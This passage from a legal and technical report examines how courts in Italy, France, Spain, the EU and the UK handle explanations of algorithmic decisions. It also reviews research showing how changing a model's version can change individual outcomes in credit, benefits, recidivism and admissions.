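Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, developed similar principles without a detailed statute. After a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used software to assign thousands of teachers to posts across the country. It sent some to distant provinces, even though posts were available in the provinces they had asked for. The ministry could not give them an intelligible reason.

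In ruling 2270 of April 2019, the Council of State decided for the teachers. It treated the algorithm as an administrative rule written in mathematical form, subject to the same standards as any other. Citizens and judges must be able to learn who created the algorithm, how they created it, how it makes decisions, which priorities it applies and which data it treats as relevant. The ministry must also translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it. It was impossible to understand how the software had assigned the posts, and the judges held that this was enough to invalidate the procedure. Unlike Chubbs in California, the teachers did not have to identify a particular error.

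In three further rulings in December 2019, numbered 8472 to 8474, the Council of State rejected the lower court's view that such decisions were unsuitable for software, and set conditions for its use. People must be able to find out that an algorithm exists and understand its logic, a human must be able to check and overrule it, and it must not discriminate. The judges gave no weight to the software companies' wish for confidentiality, reasoning that a company that supplies a tool for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with it.

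These rulings go further than Smith's in Houston because they require a government to be able to explain its rule even if a supplier considers it secret. They do not expressly require the government to preserve every version of the rule. But the postings the teachers complained about were several years old by the time of the rulings, and only the version in force when they were made could explain them.

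### France's family-benefits score

The Houston and Italian cases concerned a supplier's commercial secrets. Governments also withhold algorithms because they fear people will use the information to cheat. France's family-benefits agency, the CNAF, gives each recipient household a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that it has been overpaid. The agency is more likely to investigate households with high scores.

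La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, asked for the source code. The agency released the models it had used between 2010 and 2018 but withheld the one then in use, arguing that releasing it would help people evade checks. The group's analysis of the old code, published in November 2023, showed that a household's score rose with low income, unemployment, living in a poor neighbourhood, and receiving the allowance for disabled adults while working. The agency replied that it was looking for overpayments, most of which result from honest mistakes, and that people with complicated or changing circumstances are more likely to make such mistakes.

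The agency's objection has some merit. If people knew that a particular change in their declared income would trigger a check, some of them could avoid declaring it. But most of the factors in the old models are hard to manipulate. Few people will move house or give up a disability allowance to lower their risk score. Releasing a model only after the agency has replaced it reduces the danger of cheating while still letting outsiders study how the agency selected people. Cheats could still benefit somewhat, since a new model may keep many of the old factors.

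This compromise was of limited use to somebody under investigation in 2023. They could calculate how the model from 2014 to 2018 would have scored them, but not whether the current one had given disability more weight or dropped it. Here, the information the public can have depends on the version of the model. The four items in the French decree may not help either, because the agency can argue that the score only selects households for a check and that an investigator makes the decision. Defendants face a similar difficulty when police use face recognition only to generate a lead.

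In October 2024, fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net, asked France's highest administrative court to stop the agency from using the score.

### Spain's BOSCO judgment

The concern that disclosure would help people cheat is weaker when software decides who is eligible for a benefit, because the conditions are already published in law. Knowing that large families get a discount does not help a small family qualify. In Spain, for example, a ministry program called BOSCO checks whether applicants for an electricity discount meet the legal conditions, which depend on factors such as income and family size.

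Civio, a Spanish transparency foundation, asked for BOSCO's specification, test results and source code in 2018. The national transparency council told the ministry to release the specification and test results but not the code. Civio worked out from these documents that BOSCO was refusing people who were entitled to the discount, including some who received a widow's pension. An outsider could therefore find a serious error without the code or a version number, by comparing the program's stated behaviour with the law. But Civio could not tell from the documents whether the code departed from the specification, as it had in the Arkansas care algorithm.

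The ministry argued that the code was its intellectual property and that publishing it would endanger the system's security. Two lower courts agreed. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) calls the intellectual property argument an excuse. The security argument is more serious, because BOSCO uses personal data from other government databases and an attacker who can read the code may find a way to break into the system.

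In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) ordered the ministry to hand over the code. According to the headnote in a second Tribunal Supremo text of the judgment, the judges described access to public information as a constitutional right that individuals can enforce against the administration. Intellectual property could limit that right, but a court had to weigh the two. The ministry owned the program and did not sell it, so it had no business to protect, whereas people's access to a social benefit depended on the program's result. The court accepted that disclosure carries some security risk but did not think this justified complete secrecy. Outside scrutiny can also uncover weaknesses, and a ministry that knows others will read its code has a reason to write it carefully.

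The court's answer on security might not apply to a program like the French risk score, which depends partly on surprise. Disclosing the source code also does not guarantee that an applicant can check an old refusal. Seven years passed between Civio's request and the judgment, and government programs rarely stay unchanged for that long. Someone BOSCO refused in 2018 would need the code from that year and the data other agencies supplied about them at the time.

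## The GDPR right to an explanation of what was actually applied, 2016 to 2026

Unlike the French and Italian rules on public algorithms, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that has applied since May 2018, binds companies such as banks and phone companies. It places most of its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that people subject to certain automated decisions can require the controller to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A controller that has updated its software since making the decision may be unable to give that explanation unless it knows which version it used, although the Court did not mention model versions.

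### The articles and recitals

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision, express their point of view and ask for a human to intervene.

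Articles 13 and 14 apply when a controller obtains personal data from the person or from another source. They require a controller that makes decisions covered by Article 22 to disclose this and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and envisaged consequences for the person. Article 15(1)(h) lets people request the same information, including after a decision.

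Among these provisions, only recital 71 mentions an explanation, listing "an explanation of the decision reached" as one of the safeguards for people subject to automated decisions. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law but do not create duties on their own. Under recital 63, access to personal data should not adversely affect trade secrets or software copyright, but a controller should not use this as a reason to refuse all information.

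### The dispute over whether the right existed

In 2017, before the GDPR took effect, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it contained no right to have an individual decision explained. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining why it produced a particular result. Articles 13 and 14 require information when the controller obtains the data, usually before any decision, so the information can only be about the system in general. Article 15 uses the same words, including "envisaged" consequences, and they thought it should have the same meaning. The drafting history also supported them, since the European Parliament had wanted an explanation among the binding safeguards but the final text mentioned it only in a recital.

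Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same journal later that year. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also rejected the sharp division between a system and its decisions. If a program always gives the same output for the same inputs, someone who knows how it works and what its inputs were can derive the result.

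The lending example supports this reply, but only if the general description covers the version used for the decision. An applicant who has the full formula of version 2 can work out the score of 56 without further explanation. But if the lender described version 1 when the applicant opened an account and then switched to version 2, the applicant would calculate a score of 60 and expect to pass.

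### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

Credit agencies could also avoid explaining their scores by saying that they did not make decisions. SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, gave a lender a woman's credit score, and the lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and, in broad terms, how it calculated scores. It withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

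In December 2023 the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise an applicant could be unable to get an explanation, because the lender usually doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores and the agency has not formally made a decision.

Under US law, by contrast, a refusal notice must state that the credit agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. The CJEU's approach puts the duty to explain on the agency, which is most likely to know which version of the scoring model it ran. The explanation can still be incomplete, because the agency may not know the lender's cut-off. In the worked example, the agency could explain the score of 56, but only the lender could add that applicants needed 58.

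Applicants also have to show that the lender relied strongly on the score. A lender can dispute this by noting that a loan officer reviewed the whole file, and the applicant will rarely know how closely the officer reviewed it.

### Uber and Ola drivers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had considered this kind of human review in April 2023, in three rulings on cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Most of the drivers worked in the United Kingdom but sued in the Netherlands, where the companies had their European data operations. Some wanted to know why Uber had deactivated their accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Others asked how the companies' systems allocated rides, set fares and scored drivers.

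Uber said that its staff had reviewed the deactivations. The court was not persuaded that their review was much more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied and Uber had to explain the decisions. The court also ordered disclosure of information about other automated systems, including the fraud probability scores that Ola gave its drivers. The companies had to disclose the main factors and their weight in enough detail for drivers to understand the result, but not source code. They could not rely on trade secrecy to withhold everything.

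The drivers had sued in 2020, and companies often update software that detects fraud or sets fares. An accurate answer in 2023 therefore required knowing how the software had worked several years earlier. In October 2023 a Dutch court found that Uber had not properly complied with the ruling on deactivations and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

### A phone contract at €10 a month

The leading case on what a controller must explain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused to give or extend a contract costing €10 a month to a customer, identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

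CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order, claiming that any information beyond what it had already given her was a trade secret. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that the agency had broken Article 15(1)(h). The agency had told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which was not enough for her to understand how it had arrived at the score.

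The ruling was final, but CK got no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which had to determine what information the agency had to give her.

The judges in Vienna noticed that the score and other information the agency had sent CK indicated very good credit standing, yet the assessment the phone operator received had led the operator to regard her as unable to pay €10 a month. Either the agency had produced two different assessments or it had wrongly described the one it used.

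### The expert's list

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed at least:

1. the personal data the agency had used to build its factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
2. the mathematical formula behind the score;
3. the value the agency had given her for each factor;
4. the exact intervals within which different data get the same value, for example if everyone aged 30 to 39 receives the same number of points.

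This resembles the list in the French decree, and it would let CK calculate the score herself. But it would not prove that the agency had used this formula at the time. The expert therefore also wanted a list of other people's scores from the six months before and the six months after hers, all produced with the same calculation rule. The expert's report asked for at least 25 comparable cases, according to Advocate General Richard de la Tour's opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2024). An Advocate General advises the CJEU's judges, who need not follow the advice.

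The lending example shows why it is important that all the cases use the same calculation rule. Suppose the refused applicant knows that the formula has a starting figure, a weight for late payments and a weight for years in the job, but does not know their values. Three other applicants' scores are enough to find them.

| | All three scored by version 2 | One scored by version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No late payments, two years in the job | 68 | 68 |
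| One late payment, two years in the job | 60 | 62 (version 1) |
| One late payment, three years in the job | 64 | 64 |
| Weight this implies for a late payment | −8 | −6 |
| Weight this implies for a year in the job | +4 | +2 |
| Starting figure this implies | 60 | 64 |
| Score this implies for the refused applicant | 56 | 58 |

In the middle column, the applicant recovers the formula and confirms the score of 56. In the last column, one comparison comes from before the update, so the applicant works out a formula that the lender never used and concludes that the correct score was 58, a passing score. This looks like strong evidence of a mistake, although version 2 worked as the developer intended.

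A longer list would probably expose the mixture because no single formula would fit all the cases. The applicant still couldn't tell whether the developer had updated the model or the program had made random errors. To compile a reliable list, the agency has to know when it changed its rule, so it must keep some record of versions, even if it never shows that record to anyone.

### What the Court required

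The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result, which effectively settled the 2017 dispute. Its main reason, close to Selbst and Powles's, was that people cannot properly use their Article 22(3) right to contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. The court did not adopt the expert's list.

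The controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used. The controller must give this explanation even when the process is complex.

Sending someone only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a company like Dun & Bradstreet might meet it by telling the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. In the lending example, the lender could write that the applicant would have passed with one late payment instead of two, or with one more year in the job.

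Such an explanation is easy to understand, but its accuracy depends on the model version. Suppose the lender has since introduced version 3, which subtracts 10 points for each late payment instead of 8. An applicant with two late payments and four years in the job scores 60 and passes under version 2, but scores 56 and is refused under version 3. A lender that used its current model to explain the old decision would wrongly tell the applicant that another year in the job would have made no difference. The applicant might also want to know about version 3 before applying again, but the words "actually applied" do not cover advice about a future decision.

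The Court also addressed the contradiction in CK's case between the profile the agency produced for the phone operator and the favourable result based on "equal weighting". If the agency had failed to send her that profile, she could obtain it under her right of access to her own data. An explanation of the difference between the two would be part of the logic involved, so the agency had to explain how it had obtained the result of the actual profiling.

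Richard de la Tour had proposed a more demanding test, under which the information had to be complete enough for CK to verify that it was accurate and that there was an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. He nevertheless thought that controllers did not have to disclose their algorithms, because people without technical expertise could not understand them. These two positions are hard to combine, because a plain description of the factors and their weights can be consistent with a refusal and still be false, and someone who has only the description cannot tell.

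The judges did not repeat his test. For scorecards as short as the lending formula, this leaves people with less information than they could use. The judgment does not prevent a controller from supplying a formula with an explanation, but a controller that prefers to give only a summary can argue that the Court required nothing more. The applicant then has to trust the summary, much as American borrowers have to trust the reasons in an adverse action notice.

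### Handing secrets to a court or authority

A judge or regulator may be able to check information that is withheld from the applicant. A controller that believes the required information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see.

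Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a country cannot fix in advance the result of a balancing exercise that must be done case by case.

Under this procedure the controller cannot make the final decision on its own claim to secrecy, whereas Northpointe largely could in *Loomis*. CK also did not have to show specifically why she needed the formula, the requirement that defeated Martell Chubbs in California. The comparison cases could go to the Vienna court without CK seeing other people's credit data.

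But as the Vienna court itself pointed out, if only the judge sees the details, the person may be unable to tell whether the information is accurate, or to contest the decision. The judge may also need an expert to tell whether it is accurate. The EU's directive on trade secrets offers a better model. In lawsuits about stolen secrets, it requires that at least one person from each side, and that side's lawyers, be able to see the confidential material. The CJEU did not guarantee as much to people who make access requests.

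### What "actually applied" implies for version records

On the narrower of two readings, the judgment does not require a controller to identify or keep the model version it used. The Court thought an explanation should let an ordinary person understand a result and contest it, and a label such as "version 4.2" does neither. The Court did not require a controller to give the person its full formula, and the GDPR has no express rule that a controller must archive old models. A controller could write a good explanation at the time of each decision and keep the text, so that later updates to the model would not affect it. The controller also has a reason not to keep everything, because the GDPR requires that personal data, including the inputs to old decisions, be stored no longer than necessary.

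On the broader reading, a controller's duty to explain what it "actually applied" implies a duty to be able to find that out. The phrase is in the Court's formal ruling as well as its reasoning. In CK's case, the agency produced her profile before October 2019 and the CJEU ruled in February 2025, so an accurate explanation had to describe a calculation more than five years old. If the agency had since changed its model and kept no record of the old one, its staff could describe only a procedure that it had not applied to her.

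An older case, *Rijkeboer* (2009), also supports the broader reading. Rotterdam kept only one year of records showing who had received residents' data, though it kept the data themselves for much longer. The CJEU held that the right of access covers the past, and that such a short period was not a fair balance unless longer storage would be an excessive burden. The case is only an analogy, because it concerned recipients of data rather than scoring models and was decided under an earlier law. But it suggests that a controller cannot avoid an access request by deleting the relevant records early.

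The readings conflict less than they seem to, because the narrower one is persuasive about what the applicant must receive and the broader one about what the controller must know. An explanation stored at the time of the decision would satisfy both as long as nobody disputed it. In CK's case, however, the Vienna court doubted the explanation. A court that has reason to think an explanation is false needs something to compare it with, such as the old formula and settings or a set of scores attributable to a single version.

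Under Article 58 of the GDPR, data protection authorities can obtain all the information they need from a controller, so they could request a model's version history even if the applicant never sees it. A controller must also be able to demonstrate that it has complied with the GDPR's principles. Neither provision mentions model versions, but a company with no record of them will find it harder to show that its explanation is true.

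The records should also cover the configuration, because CK's two results could have differed without an update. For example, the same model could have used different weights for phone companies or a different address database.

### Austrian cases since the judgment

An Austrian court has since applied the judgment to another credit agency, as reported in PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. The agency had told the person who requested information that it made no automated decisions. The court disagreed because, as in SCHUFA, other companies relied substantially on the agency's scores when deciding on contracts. It found that the agency had broken Article 15(1)(h) and must explain the procedures and principles it had actually applied.

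In a larger Austrian dispute, the privacy organisation noyb announced a class action in June 2026 against CRIF, one of the country's biggest credit agencies. According to noyb's *Secret scoring* (2026), CRIF holds the names, birth dates and addresses of almost all adults in Austria, and for 90% of those affected it bases the score primarily on address, gender and age. noyb argues that such data do not allow any real conclusion about whether somebody will pay.

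If noyb is right, the version matters little to most of these people. They object to the choice of factors, and an explanation that names the factors is enough to make that argument. The version would matter more to someone seeking compensation for a particular refusal, if CRIF had changed the factors or their weights over the years.

### Proposed changes to the EU rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital laws. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes two changes to Article 22. The first would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of situations in which they are allowed. The second would let a controller treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

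EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that a prohibition with limited exceptions would become a permission with conditions. The distinction matters because the CJEU had held in SCHUFA that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. But the change would not remove the right to an explanation, which is in Article 15. A looser contract exception could even give more people that right, since lenders would have less reason to add a nominal human reviewer to keep their decisions outside Article 22.

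EU member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, have resisted the first change. By March 2026 a Council draft appeared to have dropped it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's May compromise text, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again gave people a "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions. It kept much of the second change, with a recital stating that a controller may automate a decision that a human could also have taken. The Council presidency's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), listed no further changes to these passages.

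An amendment to Article 12 could affect more people who want to contest a decision. The Commission proposed letting controllers refuse access requests, or charge for them, if people abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A driver who wants a job back or a customer who wants a phone contract might seem to have another purpose. The May text instead required the controller to demonstrate an "abusive intention". However, one of its recitals gave the example of a request intended "to adversely affect a judicial procedure", which a company facing a lawsuit could try to apply to a claimant looking for evidence. In June the presidency was still asking member states whether reasonable grounds to believe a request was abusive should be enough.

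The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), from the German news site netzpolitik.org, reported that the European Parliament was expected to settle its position in February. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission would then negotiate, so the existing Article 22 remains in force for now. The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation of some decisions.

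### The United Kingdom's 2025 reform

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, and has since moved in the direction the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which allow organisations to make solely automated decisions with significant effects on more legal grounds. The stricter limits remain for decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

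A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". This wording should prevent companies from relying on symbolic review like that rejected by the Amsterdam court, although British courts will have to decide how much involvement is meaningful. The organisation must provide information about the decision and let the person make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result, but none of these safeguards mentions the model version.

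People in the UK can also still request meaningful information about the logic involved. But the CJEU decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* after the UK had left the EU, so British courts may take it into account without having to follow it. The ruling lets refused applicants in the EU insist on an explanation of the procedure the agency actually applied, while an applicant in the UK would first have to persuade a judge that the same words in British law mean the same thing.

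## Experiments on how far a model version changes a decision, 2019 to 2026

The model version matters most to people who would have got a different result under another one. In the worked example, versions 1 and 2 disagreed only about a narrow band of applicants. Since 2019 computer scientists have tried to measure how wide that band is for models trained on real records. They usually build several models, run them on the same people and count the disagreements.

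### Ambiguity and discrepancy

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that several models can fit the same data about equally well and still explain them differently. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, applied this idea to predictions about individuals. They defined predictive multiplicity as the existence of several models of about equal accuracy that give different predictions for the same person, and proposed two ways to measure it. Both start from a baseline model, the one a developer would normally deploy, and a set of rivals that are almost as accurate:

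- *ambiguity* is the share of people for whom at least one rival gives a different prediction from the baseline;
- *discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developer replaced the baseline with a single rival.

Their example has 100 data points in four groups of 25. Suppose that each point is a person and that the models predict reoffending.

| Group of 25 | What happened | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
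|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did not reoffend | No | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | Reoffended | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Reoffended | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Did not reoffend | Yes | No | No | No |

Each model is wrong about one group, so all four are 75% accurate. Replacing the baseline model, A, with B changes the predictions for the 50 people in groups 3 and 4. Replacing it with C or D also changes 50 predictions, so the discrepancy is 50%. But every group's prediction changes under at least one of the three replacements, so the ambiguity is 100%.

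Ambiguity measures how many people could argue that an equally good model would have decided in their favor. Discrepancy better reflects the effect of an update, because a court or lender can only switch to one new model at a time.

Accuracy limits how much two models can disagree. If they give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so their rate of disagreement can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models that each misjudge 5% of people can disagree on at most 10% of them. If each misjudges a third of people, they could disagree on up to two-thirds.

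### Rival models of reoffending

Predictions of reoffending are often wrong, which leaves plenty of room for models to differ. Marx and colleagues used eight US criminal justice datasets of 5,380 to 114,522 people each. Two came from the Florida records that ProPublica collected for its analysis of Northpointe's COMPAS software. They trained their own simple points-based models on the data, so their results are not about COMPAS itself.

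The baseline models misclassified 31% to 38% of the people they were trained on. For each person, the researchers searched for the most accurate model that reversed the baseline's prediction. If that model's error rate was within one percentage point of the baseline's, the person counted towards the ambiguity.

Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight datasets. For rearrest in the COMPAS data it was 44%, and the discrepancy was 17%. For violent rearrest, the choice of model could change the prediction for 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which examines risk probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions, reports a different pattern, with an ambiguity of 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. Which group the choice of model affects most therefore seems to depend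 on the data and the definition of ambiguity.

The figures of 44% and 17% come from a deliberate search for models that disagree. Marx and colleagues also trained 1,100 models in a more ordinary way, by varying two standard settings, and found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. These figures are probably a better guide to the effect of a developer's routine choices.

For people in the ambiguous group, the choice of model decided the prediction. To argue this, they would have to know which model was used. For everyone else, no rival model within the margin would have changed the prediction. The experiment does not suggest that knowing the version is enough, because the researchers found the disagreements by running the rival models, which someone with only a version number cannot do.

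### Retraining the same model

Developers often update a system by changing the data and keeping the method. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested how much a prediction depends on which records the model is trained on. They resampled a training set 101 times, so that each copy repeated some records and left others out. On each copy they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. They ran all 101 models on the same people.

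Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of the models, picked at random, agree about a person. If *a* models predict yes and *b* predict no, it equals

1 − 2*ab* ÷ (101 × 100)

A unanimous result gives 1, an 83 to 18 split gives about 0.70, and a 51 to 50 split gives just under 0.50.

In the COMPAS data, about half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, meaning that equally defensible models were about as likely to disagree about them as to agree. In an income dataset, most people scored above 0.9.

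Cooper and colleagues proposed taking a vote across the models and making no prediction when they disagree too much. In the income data, the error rate among the people this method set aside was close to 40%, compared with 17% for a single random forest across everyone. The drawback is that the method can leave many people without a prediction, and with a minimum self-consistency of 0.75 it would do so for almost half of the people in the COMPAS data.

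If models were evenly split on a person's case, knowing the version number would be of little use to that person. Knowing about the split would help more, but a developer that trained only one model would not know about it.

Resampling is a harsher test than most updates. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) describes an experiment closer to a real update. The researchers trained a neural network on part of a dataset and then again on all of it, and counted the people whose prediction changed. The first model had 95% of the records in the small update and half in the large one.

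| Data | Changed after the small update | Changed after the large update |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Credit | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| Mortgages | 0.7% | 4.2% |

Overall performance hardly changed. A second type of network, designed to estimate its own uncertainty, was less stable, and the large update changed between 6.7% and 12% of its predictions.

For most people in these datasets, the model version made no difference to the result. But if a lender used a model like the credit model to decide 100,000 applications, a small update would change the result in about 2,900 of them. A court applying *Mathews v. Eldridge* could regard 2.9% as too few to justify an expensive safeguard, and a changed prediction is not necessarily wrong.

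The developer may be able to tell in advance whose predictions are at risk of changing. For between 73% and 91% of the people whose predictions changed after a small update, alternatives to the first model had already disagreed. A lender could send such applications to a loan officer without telling anyone a version number.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that small variations in training also change medical predictions for individual patients, even when the models' overall performance is statistically indistinguishable.

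### Catalonia's prisons

More recent evidence suggests that good models of reoffending can agree more than the early studies implied. Catalan prisons have used the risk assessment tool RisCanvi since 2009, and staff consider its results when they advise on parole and prison conditions. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. They built 78 new points-based models of similar accuracy and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

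On average, any two of the models agreed about a person 91% of the time, although they weighted the same facts quite differently. They disagreed mostly about people close to the cut-off. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have helped the models agree: a worse record could never lower a person's score, and error rates had to be similar across groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

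The contrast with the earlier results is smaller than it looks. All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of the people, so at least one model gave a different answer for roughly 30%. That share corresponds to the ambiguity measure, which was 44% in the COMPAS data.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces. They call this a "built-in appeal", because prisoners would benefit from the most favourable model without having to find out that it exists. But the prison service would miss more people who go on to reoffend. On the 2019 releases, the policy missed 31% of them, compared with 17% for the new models before the researchers adjusted them for fairness. It wrongly labelled 28% of people who did not reoffend as future reoffenders, down from 43%.

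All these comparisons are between models of similar quality. A real update may replace a much weaker model or correct a mistake, as the change from PATTERN 1.2 to 1.3 did. RisCanvi missed 84% of the people who reoffended, but wrongly labelled only 5% of those who did not. At these error rates, it would have labelled about 8% of the people released in 2019 as future reoffenders, while the unadjusted new models would have labelled about 55%. Switching to a new model would therefore change the prediction for at least 45% of people. A prisoner might well prefer the old version, even though the new one is better at finding people who reoffend.

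### When a person makes the final decision

A changed score does not always change the decision. In *Loomis*, the judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and nobody could test that claim. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested a similar claim through a field experiment at a selective US university that received 19,545 applications in the admissions cycle studied.

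The researchers trained two models to predict admission, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years, a difference that could easily arise in an ordinary update. Both models scored applicants from 1 to 10 and were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. The average gap across all applicants was 1.49 points. Admissions officers saw only one of the two scores, chosen at random, and did not know which model had produced it.

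Among applicants with two different scores, showing officers the higher one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Officers also read essays and other materials, and the university did not use the score as a cut-off at any stage.

This is the best evidence that a model version can change a score a lot but the decision very little. It does not quite rule out an effect on the decision, because the standard error was 0.33 percentage points and the data are compatible with an increase of up to about 1.1 points in the share of applicants who got in. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an increase of that size would raise their chances by about a quarter.

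The result may not apply to officials who rely more on a score. Lee and colleagues cite research on sentencing in Virginia, where judges gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores. The loan officer who can't approve anyone with a score of 580 has no discretion in those cases. To decide whether the version mattered in a particular case, a court needs evidence of how the official used the score, which information about the software can't provide.

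### Advice that an update overturns

The CJEU suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation, and they call it recourse when it also advises the person on how to succeed next time. Following the advice takes time, and the model may change before the person applies again.

In the worked example, the refused applicant would pass under version 2 after one more year in the job. But if the lender has moved to the stricter version 3 by then, the applicant will score 56 again, and the lender will refuse the application a second time.

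Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, were among the first to study whether advice to people rejected by a model still works after the model is retrained. They trained a model and generated advice for the people it rejected. They then trained a second model of the same kind on newer data, corrected data or data from another place, and checked whether people who had followed the advice exactly would pass. They found, across data on credit, education and criminal justice, that each kind of change could invalidate the advice.

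They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the advice that is easiest to follow is the most likely to fail. Easy advice takes a person only just over the cut-off. Suppose that people who follow it clear the cut-off by *m* points on average, that these margins follow an exponential distribution, and that an update then takes *d* points off everyone's score. The advice fails for anyone whose margin is smaller than *d*, which has a probability of

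1 − e^(−*d*/*m*)

If the loss is 2 points, the advice fails for 39% of people when the average margin is 4 points and for 22% when it is 8.

The lender could have given the applicant safer advice, which was to spend two more years in the job instead of one. The score would then be 64 under version 2 and 60 under version 3, so the applicant would pass under both but have to wait a year longer. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced a method for generating advice that is meant to still work after the model is updated, and many other methods have followed.

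Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that advice meant to stay valid under many possible future models has to steer people towards records that were common among people who succeeded in the past. These records tend to belong to people in the majority, so people from smaller groups have fewer options and may have to change more.

The researchers would rather have the developer share the burden. When a developer updates a system, it can usually choose among several equally good models, and it could pick one that keeps its earlier advice valid. The researchers tested this idea in 7,020 runs on 39 datasets, each time building a set of possible replacement models and checking how much of the old advice remained valid. They report that with careful selection, advice stays valid and people have to do less to follow it. To do this, a lender would need a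 record of its past advice as well as its past models.

These experiments give a fairly strong reason to tell applicants when the model version changes. Someone refused twice could see from the version numbers on the two notices that the lender had changed its model. That would explain why the lender's advice failed, but to get the loan they would need a right to hold the lender to that advice, which the CJEU's ruling does not give them.

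### Language models under one name

The models in these experiments always give the same answer to the same input. A language model's answer can vary from one run to the next, and its developer can replace the model without changing the product's name.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When asked whether numbers were prime, GPT-4 was right 84% of the time in March and 51% in June, while GPT-3.5 improved. The models are now old, and the study did not test decisions about jobs, loans or benefits. But the results show why the name "GPT-4" alone does not identify which version a deployer used.

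To measure the effect of a version on a decision, a researcher has to separate it from random variation. Suppose an employer asks a language model whether to interview a candidate. The old version says yes in 60 of 100 runs and the new one in 40 of 100. If the employer runs each version once, the two answers will differ with a probability of

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

If the old version gives a candidate a yes in 60% of runs and the new version does so in 40%, two runs of the old version will still differ with a probability of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. A candidate who gets a no from the old version and then a yes from the new one has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the update mattered. Only repeated runs of both versions would reveal the drop.

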